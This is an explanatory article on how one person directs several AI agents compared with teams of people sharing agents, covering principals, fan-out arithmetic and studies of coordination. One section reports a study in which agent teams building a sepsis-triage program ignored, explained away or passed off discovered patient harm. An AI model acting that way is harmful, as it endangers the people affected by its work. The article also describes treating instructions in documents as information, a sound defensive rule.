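# One Person Delegating to Many AI Agents Versus Teams of People and Agents

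## What the two arrangements are and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that carries out a task by planning and using tools to take actions such as editing files, running tests, searching a database or sending an email. People hand work to agents in two broad arrangements. In the one-person arrangement, called "single-human multi-agent" in research papers, one human directs several agents. In the team arrangement, or "multi-human multi-agent", several humans and several agents work together, and more than one of the humans can give orders.

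Someone working alone with agents may give muddled or contradictory instructions, but can then sort them out. When a second person can also give orders, the two may want incompatible things. Somebody then has to decide whose instruction counts, and if no person does, an agent will end up deciding.

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its software, and six agents do much of the work: one writes code, one runs tests, one scans for security holes, one drafts the release notes, one updates the help pages, and one deploys the finished version to customers. In the one-person arrangement, a product manager directs all six. In the team arrangement, four people share the job: the product manager decides what goes into the release and when it ships, a developer is responsible for the code, a security engineer for vulnerabilities, and a support lead for what customers will read. The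 agents are the same in both arrangements, and only the people who can direct them differ.

### Agents, principals and delegation

Not everyone uses the word "agent" in the sense given above. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, found that some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tool use, planning, or some autonomous control over the order of steps. Weber adopts the widest definition, which includes components with no tools. That is too wide for questions about delegation, since a component that only returns text cannot deploy software or email a customer. The number of agents in a system also depends on the definition, so it is less certain than the number of people. An assistant that routes each request to one of ten single-purpose components contains eleven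 agents on Weber's definition and perhaps one on a stricter definition.

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should act on. The term comes from economics, where the "principal-agent problem" is what can go wrong when someone delegates a task to a party with different motives. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should also care about the interests of third parties in a conversation, but it does not work for them.

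In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), delegation includes not only splitting a task into parts but also transferring authority and responsibility, setting clear roles and boundaries, and establishing accountability for the outcome. Listing "deploy the release" as one of six jobs is only decomposition. The product manager delegates that job by giving the deployment agent the credentials to change what customers see and setting limits on their use, with someone remaining answerable if the release goes badly.

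Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, use "delegation" more narrowly, to mean giving instructions up front and leaving the agent to follow them. They treat monitoring and correction separately, as "supervision". Tomašev and colleagues include monitoring in delegation. This broader sense is more useful for longer jobs, because a person who hands over a job usually has to find out whether the agent is doing it properly.

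Agents can also delegate. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents (its subagents) and combines their results. In the simplest version that Weber describes, a manager agent divides the work once and writes a prompt for each worker, and the workers may run in parallel. In a more elaborate version, the workers report back, the manager revises its plan, and the cycle repeats until the result is good enough. The coding agents of four major providers share another design, in which one agent repeatedly reasons about the next step, uses a tool and examines the result. Some of its tools are subagents. A developer who types one request into one coding tool may already be directing several agents without intending to.

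When a person delegates to an agent that then delegates to another, the handovers form a delegation chain. Each extra step can distort the person's original intention. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents in a long chain will carry out any request that does not trigger a safety rule, and so will pass a small misreading near the top down to the last agent without questioning it.

### Four configurations and where they come from

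One or several people can work with one or several agents, which gives four configurations. Roboticists were sorting systems this way long before language-model agents existed. *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Yanco and Drury, 2002) proposes writing the number of people over the number of robots as an unreduced fraction, so two people with four robots are 2/4, not 1/2. If the numbers vary during operation, the fraction can contain a range.

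The ratio of people to robots is not enough to describe an arrangement, because it leaves out whether the people coordinate before giving commands. Suppose one person orders a sandwich from a delivery robot and another orders a steak. The robot has to choose which meal to deliver first. Now suppose a firefighter and an emergency medical technician agree on where a search robot should look, then send it one command. Both cases have two people and one robot, a ratio of 2/1, but only the delivery robot has to deal with competing orders.

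*Classifying Human-Robot Interaction* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) keeps this distinction in its revised taxonomy. It uses "team" for people or robots that coordinate among themselves and "multiple" for those that act independently. The human side and the robot side can each be one, a team or multiple, which makes nine combinations. Yanco and Drury included eight and deliberately left out "multiple humans, multiple robots", reasoning that some coordination has to happen on one side or the other.

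The survey by Zou and colleagues uses the same four basic configurations for language-model agents. An appendix table classifies 50 systems by whether one or several humans collaborate with one or several agents. A count of its rows gives 26 systems with one human and one agent, 16 with one human and several agents, 3 with several humans and one agent, and 5 with several of both. So 42 of the 50 involve a single human. The table doesn't record whether several humans agree before they speak to the agents, the question that led Yanco and Drury to go beyond the ratio.

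Zou and colleagues chose the rows as representative work, so these figures are not market shares, and a different selection would give different proportions. If anything, the five team systems make the category look larger than it is. They are AssistantX, A2C, M3HF, SOTOPIA and an extension of BPMN, a notation for modelling business processes. SOTOPIA simulates social behaviour, and the BPMN extension is a way to describe work shared by people and agents. Neither is much like a group of colleagues working together on a release.

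*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives different results for the middle of the table. It reviews 133 empirical papers published between 2007 and 2024, all with real human participants. Researchers in this literature often study one agent among several people, for example to learn whether it can mediate a conflict. Several agents with one person are "relatively uncommon", and researchers mostly treat those agents as part of the technical equipment. Zou and colleagues found the opposite, with 3 systems that place one agent among several people and 16 that give one person several agents. The surveys probably differ because Wang and colleagues searched human-computer interaction venues, where the effect of a machine on a group is a standard topic, while Zou and colleagues collected systems built on language models.

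The two reviews agree that there is little research on several people working with several agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of an experiment with two humans and three agents. It studied backchanneling (the small signals listeners give to show they are following), which is very different from delegating a software release.

Wang and colleagues put the agents first in their notation, so "1vN" means one agent with several humans and "Nv1" means several agents with one human. Someone who moves between the two reviews and is used to "single-human multi-agent" will naturally read "1vN" as one human with many agents and get the findings backwards.

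| Configuration | Agents-first code | Systems in the survey's table | Example from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one agent | 1v1 | 26 | The developer works with the coding agent |
| One human, several agents | Nv1 | 16 | The product manager directs all six agents |
| Several humans, one agent | 1vN | 3 | The product manager and the security engineer both direct the deployment agent |
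| Several humans, several agents | NvN | 5 | Four people work with six agents |

### Count the people whose instructions bind the agents

Real systems are rarely labeled as one arrangement or the other. The way to tell is to count the people whose instructions the agents must follow, rather than everyone present. For example, a group chat may contain twelve people and an agent that obeys only one of them.

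An instruction binds an agent if the agent should act on it without first checking with someone else. One can classify the release by asking, for each person, whether the deployment agent should wait until Monday if that person told it to and nobody else said anything, then asking the same kind of question about the other five agents and their jobs. If the answer is yes for only one person across all six agents, the release is a one-person arrangement, however many colleagues are watching. If the answer is yes for two or more people working on the same task, it is a team arrangement.

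An agent may take orders from people other than those it should obey. If an agent connected to a group chat treats every message as an order, for example, it has as many principals in practice as the chat has members. Classifying an arrangement carefully means checking both whose orders the agents are meant to follow under the organisation chart and whose orders they actually accept.

Commercial agents also have principals in the background. Anthropic lists three types for Claude: Anthropic itself, "operators" who build products on the model, and "users" who interact with it. It generally gives them trust in that order, though not as a strict hierarchy. The test should count only the people who direct the task at hand. If it counted every principal, hardly any Claude system would have just one, and the test would be useless. Anthropic's rules and the operator's standing configuration set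 the limits those people work within. An administrator who wrote the configuration last year isn't counted, but one who rewrites it during release week to steer the agents is. A developer who builds an application and then uses it is both operator and user but counts once, since Anthropic defines the roles by a party's place in the conversation.

A colleague who only answers an agent's questions does not change the arrangement. If the agent that drafts the release notes asks someone in finance for the new subscription price, the reply is information. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs the same way, as information rather than commands. If a user shares an email that says "send this to all customers", Claude should note the request and then act on its principals' guidance.

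The case is harder when the finance colleague adds, "and don't publish before Thursday." Although this is phrased as an order, under the test it is still information, which the agent should take back to the product manager, unless the product manager has told it to follow finance on publication dates. If so, the colleague is a principal, but only for those dates. Similarly, Anthropic's rules for Claude let an operator extend a user's permissions up to the operator's own level.

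People can be closer to the work than this and still make no decisions that bind the agents. Yanco and Drury use Jean Scholtz's list of the roles people can have around a robot: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic or programmer, and bystander. The bystander controls nothing but needs some idea of what the robot is doing, like someone who walks into a room where a robot vacuum is running. Staff who answer customers' calls on release day are in much the same position. An agent can also hand work to a person. Tomašev and colleagues include this in their account of delegation and give the example of ride-hailing, where software assigns drivers their jobs and sets the order. The driver is plainly not the software's principal, and an assistant whom the help-page agent asks for a screenshot is not that agent's principal either.

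Next, suppose the product manager speaks only to one of the six agents, which acts as orchestrator and passes work to the other five. Those five now have a principal that is not human. For Claude, Anthropic specifies that an orchestrator acts as operator or user towards its subagents, and that whatever they send back counts as input, not instruction. This is still one person delegating to many agents, because the test is how many people are involved. Adding fifty more subagents would make the product manager's job harder, but it would not create a team arrangement.

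A person with a veto counts as a principal. Suppose the security engineer cannot assign work to the deployment agent but can order it to stop. That power is a form of direction as well as a check on the product manager, because the agent can receive "deploy" and "stop" within the same minute from two people it must obey, and it needs a rule for which order to follow. If the security engineer can only advise the product manager, who then decides whether to tell the agent to stop, the agent needs no such rule and the arrangement still has one principal.

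The test and Yanco and Drury's taxonomy differ in one common situation. Suppose four people argue, agree on a plan, and have the product manager type it in. If the agents obey only the product manager, the test counts one person. Yanco and Drury would call the four a "human team" because they agreed on the command. Both descriptions are correct. The taxonomy describes how the people work together, while counting binding instructions shows whether the agents can ever face a disagreement between people, which matters to whoever configures them.

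The answer can also change during a project. If the developer takes over all six agents while the product manager is on leave, the release has one principal in each week but two across both weeks. Problems are most likely around the handover, when an instruction from the first week may still be in force but the person who gave it is away. A range, as in Yanco and Drury's fraction, is a sensible way to record such cases.

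### Shared agents and personal agents

Team arrangements contain two kinds of agent: shared agents, which take instructions from more than one person, and personal agents, which serve one owner but deal with other people and their agents. In the release, the deployment agent is shared, because the product manager tells it when to ship and the security engineer can tell it to hold. The coding agent is personal because only the developer directs it, although it has to answer questions when the security engineer's scanning agent finds a suspicious function.

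People who share an agent may give it competing instructions. Yanco and Drury suggested that a delivery robot might take orders in the sequence they arrive, which works when the robot can eventually satisfy everybody. It doesn't work when one person says "ship tonight" and another says "hold the release", because obeying one means disobeying the other. The agent then needs a rule that ranks the people or divides authority among them. Theorists have built formal models of an agent with several principals to study what such a rule can achieve.

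It is normally clear whom a personal agent serves. It is harder to settle what the agent may reveal to other people, which of their requests it may grant, and how it can tell its owner from an impostor. Experimenters have tested this by letting non-owners interact with other people's agents. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation in which Claude acts for one person and another agent acts for somebody else. It intends Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests, and Claude need not follow the other agent's instructions. Colleagues working on a release want the same outcome, so their agents have more reason to cooperate than two negotiators do, but the lines of authority are the same. A request from the security engineer's agent does not bind the developer's agent unless the developer has arranged that it should.

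Personal agents also bring back the ninth combination, "multiple humans, multiple robots", which Yanco and Drury omitted. Four people who each direct their own agents on unrelated projects are more accurately described as four one-person arrangements in the same office, although they look like this combination. When they work on a release, they cannot stay separate, because the developer's agents produce the code that the security engineer's agent scans and the support lead's agents describe to customers. Somebody has to coordinate a shared task, which is a fair reason to leave the ninth combination out.

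### How many links are possible

A simple count gives a sense of how much there is to coordinate. With *h* humans and *m* agents, the number of pairs that could communicate is

*hm* + *h*(*h* − 1)/2 + *m*(*m* − 1)/2.

The terms count person-agent pairs, pairs of people, and pairs of agents, in that order. The product manager alone with six agents has 6 + 0 + 15 = 21 possible links. Four people with the same six agents have 24 + 6 + 15 = 45, so adding three people more than doubles the total. Of the 24 new links, 18 connect a person to an agent, and an agent could receive instructions through any of them.

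The total number of possible links is a poor guide to which arrangement one is looking at, because it depends only on the number of participants. One person with nine agents also has 45 possible links, but only 9 of them join a person to an agent, compared with 24 in the team of four people and six agents, and none joins two people. That person may have far too much to read, but has no colleague who could tell the same agent to do the opposite.

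The formula also counts possible links rather than work, and good design leaves most of those links unused. If the product manager speaks only to one orchestrator, and the orchestrator speaks to the other five agents, only 6 of the 21 links are used.

The team of four can also work with few of its possible links. Suppose the developer directs the coding and testing agents, the support lead directs the agents for release notes and help pages, and the security engineer directs the scanning agent. The product manager and the security engineer share the deployment agent. That makes seven links between people and agents. If the other three people coordinate through the product manager, that adds three links between people. If the code passes from the coding agent to the testing agent, then to the scanning agent and then to the deployment agent, that adds three links between agents. The release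 then needs 13 of the 45 possible links. If the support lead messages the deployment agent directly on release night, that adds a fourteenth, and whoever configured the agent should have decided beforehand whether it will follow the support lead's instructions.

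## Working alone with several agents and finding the limit

A product manager who directs all six release agents alone repeatedly splits the work, briefs each agent, lets the agents run, reviews what comes back and combines the results. Every step takes some of the manager's attention. The number of agents one person can handle depends on how much attention each agent needs and how long it can work without any.

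### From splitting the task to combining the results

The split should follow the dependencies between jobs. In the release, the code must be tested and scanned before deployment, but agents can write the release notes and help pages during the coding, because these depend only on the list of features. If coding takes three hours, testing and scanning an hour each, and deployment half an hour, the release takes at least five and a half hours, however many agents write documentation. To finish sooner, the manager has to shorten a job in that chain, for example by giving two coding agents separate parts of the program.

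Every part of a task also needs an owner. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents that can start their own subagents with the same agents working alone. In one run, the main agent had to rebuild a software library. It gave five subagents the parsers, scripts, documentation, example environments and a mock client, but left the core module unassigned. The rebuilt library passed none of the official tests.

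The brief has to contain whatever an agent can't find out for itself, since each agent normally sees only its own conversation. A coding agent needs to know which features to build, which files it may change, how long it has and how to check its own work. Where the work of two agents has to fit together, both need the same description of how it fits. Li and colleagues describe a run in which one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". This and similar mismatches caused nine failures in the first combined test.

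While the agents run, the user can talk to each of them or only to an orchestrator. Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Orchestration*, expect talking to each agent to put more strain on the user, because an orchestrator can plan, delegate and track progress for them. With an orchestrator, however, the user sees less of what the agents are doing. Some interfaces compensate by showing the plan first. In Magentic-UI, a chat interface to a ready-made team of agents, the orchestrator proposes a step-by-step plan that the user can edit and must approve.

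*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype built to study how people edit such plans. A user can describe a change in words or alter the plan's structure directly, and can change the whole plan or one part of it, in outline or in detail. People in the user study mixed these methods and traded off effort, control and risk. In the release, if the plan has the help-page agent start before the feature list is final, the manager can fix the problem with one edit before the agents start. After that, the manager has to find and redo the pages.

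An agent that delegates work needs to leave time to combine the results. Kimi Code, one of the coding agents that Li and colleagues studied, had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, as if they had two hours. Two reported back before the deadline. The main agent never combined or tested the pieces, some commands were missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Collecting the pieces as they arrived would have left time to notice the missing commands.

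### The arithmetic of fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy. The idea comes from research on robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich observe that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. A robot's neglect time, *n*, is how long it stays above a minimum acceptable level of effectiveness without help. It then needs some of the user's time, *i*, before it can carry on. Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort because most of it is thinking rather than pressing buttons.

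Over one full cycle of *n* + *i* minutes, the robot takes up *i* minutes of the user's attention, a share of *i*/(*n* + *i*). A person has only one whole attention to divide, so the largest number of identical robots is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (*n* + *i*)/*i* = *n*/*i* + 1.

Suppose an agent runs for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review and fresh instructions. The formula gives 40/10 + 1 = 5 agents. While the first agent runs, the manager spends 10 minutes with each of the other four, finishing just as the first needs attention again. With a sixth agent, each one would run for 40 minutes, get 10 minutes of attention and wait for another 10. On average, four agents would be running at any moment, the same as with five.

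Suppose a more capable agent runs for four hours and needs an hour of review. The formula again gives 240/60 + 1 = 5, because the agent works alone for six times as long but its work also takes six times as long to review. Longer autonomous runs therefore raise the limit only if review time grows more slowly than running time.

| Time the agent runs alone | Attention it then needs | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
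| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 |

Review time might grow more slowly if the agent also supplies good tests and an accurate summary, or faster if a mistake in the first half hour affects everything it builds afterwards. The time spent briefing the agent also counts. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time, but only if its user writes instructions in formal logic, which could take so much effort that the user has less free time than before. They also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this doesn't help a user who wants it to arrive quickly.

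Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use the same notion of neglect in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface together free a person to manage other robots.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood (2004), tested a slightly different version of the formula, which divides activity time, or how long a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If a robot keeps moving while its user deals with it, as a car does, activity time includes the interaction and the two formulas agree. If it stops, the *+ 1* disappears and the 40-minute agent gets a fan-out of 4, because this version leaves out the fifth agent, which the manager is reviewing while the other four run.

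Olsen and Wood's participants searched simulated mazes with 18 robots. The researchers had eight people at a time race for prizes, because earlier participants had often collected their payment without trying very hard. They measured the average number of active robots. They repeated the race with fewer obstacles, and then with the original obstacles on a low-resolution screen that forced people to scroll.

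| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | Plans a route around obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

A person could keep more than three times as many planning robots active as simple ones. The difficulty of the maze and the quality of the screen also mattered a great deal, so the number of agents one person can run depends on the task and the tools. Olsen and Wood couldn't measure interaction time directly, since most of it happens in the user's head, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. They then checked whether it stayed the same for all three robots under one interface. It did in both races without scrolling, but with scrolling the simple robots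 took noticeably more effort than the others.

### What waiting and switching do to the limit

The timetable for five agents works because every agent finishes exactly when the manager becomes free, which real agents don't do. Suppose run times and review times vary randomly around averages of 40 and 10 minutes, following the exponential distribution used in textbook queueing models. With five agents, each finished piece of work then waits about 12 minutes before the manager starts reviewing it. On average 3.2 agents are running instead of 4, and the manager is busy only 80% of the time, because sometimes all the agents are working and there is nothing to review. A sixth agent raises the average number running to 3.5 and the average wait to 18 minutes. The limit is therefore less sudden than the formula suggests, because each extra agent contributes less and makes finished work wait longer.

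An agent may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting to the model for operators who supervise several drones. MIT course slides on the experiment list three kinds: waiting for an interaction, waiting in the queue for the operator's decision, and waiting because the operator has lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, this loss of awareness cut capacity by 36% compared with the model that left waiting out. The same cut would reduce the fan-out of 5 above to 3.2. There is no reason to expect exactly 36% in an office, but agents that stop with a question and don't alert anyone are a familiar problem.

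Switching between agents also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should take more effort as the number of robots grows. In another test, they varied the speed of the bouncing robots. At the slowest speed, people kept more than four robots active, and each interaction took 19% to 40% more effort than at the three speeds where they kept fewer than two active, as expected if monitoring and switching add to the effort.

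The two worked cases both gave a fan-out of 5, but they differ once switching time is included. If the manager needs an extra five minutes each time to recall what an agent was doing, the 40-minute agent takes up 15 minutes of the manager's time and its fan-out falls to 3.7. The four-hour agent takes up 65 minutes, and its fan-out falls only to 4.7. Long runs are better here even when review time grows in proportion to the work, because the manager switches between agents less often.

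People also interrupt sooner than they need to. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, which overestimated how long real users left them. Users redirected the robots early when they saw dead ends coming, or set short goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. An agent that could run for four hours has a neglect time of 30 minutes if its manager checks it every half hour. Checking early may be sensible, but the number to put into the formula is then how long the manager actually leaves the agent alone, not the developer's figure for how long it can work alone.

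Finally, there has to be enough separate work for every agent. In Olsen and Goodrich's example of a maze with two targets, a third robot is useless no matter how little attention it needs. They call this task saturation. The formula also treats agents as independent, but the testing agent in the release can do nothing until the coding agent delivers its work.

### Designers who ended up directing the agents themselves

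Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work*, observed people discovering their own limits in working with language-model agents. They built CrafTeam, a web application in which a user assembles a team of two to five agents, gives each a role and a personality, decides who reports to whom, and develops design ideas with them. Twelve design practitioners at technology companies in South Korea each completed three rounds of forming a team, working with it for 15 minutes and reviewing the logs. The 36 teams produced 451 ideas, only seven of which came from the people.

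At first, most participants hoped the agents would generate and improve ideas with little help. Many appointed an agent as leader or middle manager. According to the participants, these agents gave feedback without making decisions and didn't pass requests on to the right team members. The discussion kept returning to the same points. Most participants then managed every agent directly themselves.

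The agents' scores help explain the lack of direction, because they varied too little between ideas to help in choosing which to develop. Agents and participants both rated ideas on seven-point scales. The agents' average was 5.36 in the first round and 5.37 in each of the next two. The participants' average started at 3.12 and reached 4.51, and their scores varied much more from one idea to another.

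The team charts changed less than the interviews suggest. In the first round, 6 of 12 teams had a single layer of leadership, usually the participant alone, compared with 8 of 12 in the last. The change in behaviour was clearer. Participants gave feedback an average of 1.5 times in the first round and 3.17 times in the last. Every participant used the same system and there was no comparison group, so the rising scores could reflect practice, better choices of role or a growing tolerance for the agents' ideas. The study is good evidence of what these designers preferred after trying the system for about an hour, but weaker evidence that direct control produces better designs.

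Direct control was also tiring. One participant with only three agents struggled to keep up, because each request for feedback meant checking that agent's earlier work. Another found the conversations between agents too noisy to read and wanted to see only the conclusion. Several participants coped by giving each agent a single role, which made it easier to remember what the agent had done. Adding agents with similar instructions produced more output but not much more variety, and one designer compared it to "running three GPTs in parallel". Giving agents different backgrounds, such as a developer or a civil servant, led to a wider range of ideas.

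*Toward User-Orchestrated Human–Multi-Agent Teams for Co-Creation*, a position paper that draws on research with design practitioners, argues that systems for creative work should keep the user in this directing role. Schömbs and colleagues' case for an orchestrator still holds for the routine parts of a job, such as passing on files and tracking progress. In CrafTeam, the team lacked a decision about what it should aim for, and creative work needs many such decisions. A release needs fewer because tests can show whether the code works.

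### Parallel work that doesn't finish sooner

Li and colleagues measured what a coding agent gains from subagents when no person has to keep up with them. They gave 354 programming tasks to three commercial coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Each agent did each task twice, once with subagents available and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. The tasks ranged from fixing a single bug in existing software to building programs with tens of thousands of lines of code.

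The agents usually took longer when they could use subagents. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, and the agents used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. In 366 cases, an agent solved the task both with and without subagents available. The agent was faster with subagents in 102 of those cases, and at least 20% faster in only 46.

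The effect on success depended on the size of the task. SWE-bench Verified involves fixing one known fault, while LoopsBench requires long development in stages that depend on one another.

| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified: alone → with subagents | LoopsBench: alone → with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71% → 71% | 21.4% → 25.0% |
| Claude Code | 83% → 59% | 7.1% → 21.4% |
| Kimi Code | 77% → 59% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

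Claude Code's improvement on LoopsBench comes from only four extra solutions in a sample of 28 tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once in each mode. Li and colleagues also used a broader measure, the share of tests passed averaged across the three agents, which gave a similar result. Among the four long benchmarks, subagents lowered this share by 8.3 percentage points on the one with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which has the largest.

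The researchers also read all 1,062 runs with subagents available and found coordination failures in 650 of them. In one run, Kimi Code had to rebuild a tool that highlights log files. It sent 17 subagents to investigate the original tool's behaviour and waited for all their reports before writing anything. Time ran out while it was still planning, and it passed 0 of 785 tests. The subagents worked in parallel, but their work didn't speed up the one step the result depended on. A product manager would make the same mistake by starting five research agents when a release is waiting for one bug fix.

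Agents interfering with one another's files and environments caused a third of the failures, the largest group. In one run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, so one unknowingly continued with the other's test data. Li and colleagues call for isolation, synchronisation and conflict detection, but they didn't test any of these remedies. Giving each agent a separate working copy is the obvious precaution.

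Subagents were useful when the main agent could use what they produced. When a text-extraction library was rebuilt, eight subagents prepared delivery files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm, and the job took 468 seconds instead of 734. In other runs, subagents wrote rival versions for the main agent to choose from, or found an error in its work early enough to correct it. For someone working alone, this suggests starting with one agent and adding others when a large task has a part that can proceed separately, or when an independent check is worthwhile.

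### The cost of two agents talking

Even a simple task gets harder when two agents each hold half the facts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this effect with 32 puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze or scheduling meetings. They gave one agent the whole puzzle, then split it between two copies of the same model, which had to exchange messages to solve it. The collaboration tax is the single agent's score minus the pair's score. Eleven models from seven providers attempted each puzzle 50 times in each arrangement.

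On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than one agent that had all the information. The loss was 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on puzzles about relationships, and 15% on puzzles with a set of constraints to satisfy. To check whether the split information was harder to understand, Sun and colleagues gave both halves to a single agent in the same partial form. That agent scored 0.70 out of 1 on the spatial puzzles, close to the 0.75 it achieved with the whole puzzle. The pairs scored 0.43, so most of the loss came from the conversation.

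Failed conversations shared four faults. Agents stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask what their partner knew, proposed answers without first setting out the combined information, and agreed to answers without checking them. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt for each fault: cite the source of every claim, ask a specific question early, summarise both views before proposing an answer, and redo the calculation before agreeing. These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). The agents wrote longer messages but needed fewer turns.

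A manager can put the same instructions into the briefs for the coding and scanning agents. How much this would help is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues tested only pairs, on puzzles with a single checkable answer. The best current models would also probably lose less than the study's average, because the loss shrank as models became more capable and the eleven tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer among the strongest.

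### Agents that leave the whole to somebody else

Another problem is that an agent with a narrow job may see something going wrong outside it and carry on, and more capable models don't reliably solve this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams made of copies of the same model. Each team had a project-manager agent, which divided the job into eight parts, and eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another.

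In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They knew that a missed case would be fatal, that treatment cost $4,000 and that discharge cost $500. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the other 73 were all discharged, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

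The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave.

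To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. The teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data and discover that it was missing patients. When an agent discovered the problem, the team was less likely to fix it. Agents ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. For the recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently in only one model.

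People often want an agent to stay within its assigned role. A coding agent that rewrote the security scanner on its own initiative would be a nuisance at best. But if every agent keeps to its role, somebody has to be responsible for the whole result.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the safety gap between teams of agents and single agents. Code review didn't reliably close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't work either. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this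 brought all five models back to the range of single-agent results. On the recommender, it brought every model within a few points of its single-agent result except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

All the models were versions of Claude, and no person supervised the teams once they started. A human manager who tests the whole release might do as well as an agent acting as safety lead, but the experiments didn't test that. The product manager should at least write down, before splitting the work, what the finished release must never do, and give one agent the job of checking the combined result and the authority to fix it.

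### Signs that one supervisor has too many agents

The clearest sign that a manager has reached the limit is that adding an agent doesn't increase the amount of finished, accepted work. Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring fan-out by adding robots until performance stops rising. An office can do a rough version by counting accepted pieces of work per week before and after adding an agent. The tasks should be comparable, and there should be enough of them to keep every agent busy, or the plateau may reflect a shortage of work rather than the manager's limit.

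Another is a growing delay between when an agent finishes and when the manager opens its work. Most agent tools record both times. Some delay is normal, as the queueing example shows, but if it grows from day to day, the agents are producing work faster than one person can deal with it.

Shorter reviews can hide this. If the manager starts to approve 40 minutes of work after a two-minute glance, the formula gives a fan-out of 21. That figure is meaningless because nobody has checked whether the work is acceptable. When runs get longer and reviews get shorter, the manager should be able to point to a reason, such as better automatic tests.

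An overloaded manager also forgets what each agent was supposed to do and, like the designer with three agents, spends much of each review rereading the history to find out. Agents sit idle waiting for answers, or the manager discovers that two of them have been changing the same file for hours. The easiest way to test whether the load is the cause is to pause one or two agents. If the amount of accepted work stays level and the delays shrink, the paused agents were mostly adding to the queue. If output falls and the remaining work still needs more attention than one person has, the manager may need a colleague, which means two people will be able to give the agents orders.

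## Deciding whether to add people

A product manager with too much agent work to review has an obvious reason to bring in a colleague. But a colleague who can also direct the agents adds coordination work, and the release improves only if the colleague's contribution outweighs that work. It helps to know what the colleague would supply that the manager and the agents lack, and how it would reach the finished release.

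### What another person can bring

A colleague may contribute expertise. For example, the security engineer might know that one large customer still logs in by a method the new version removes. This knowledge is most valuable when it isn't in any document an agent can search.

A person may be needed for their authority, whatever their expertise. If company rules let only the security engineer accept a known vulnerability, that engineer has to make the decision, however much other people know. Experiments on performance can't show whether to include such a person, because the company needs the decision even when the release would have gone just as well without it.

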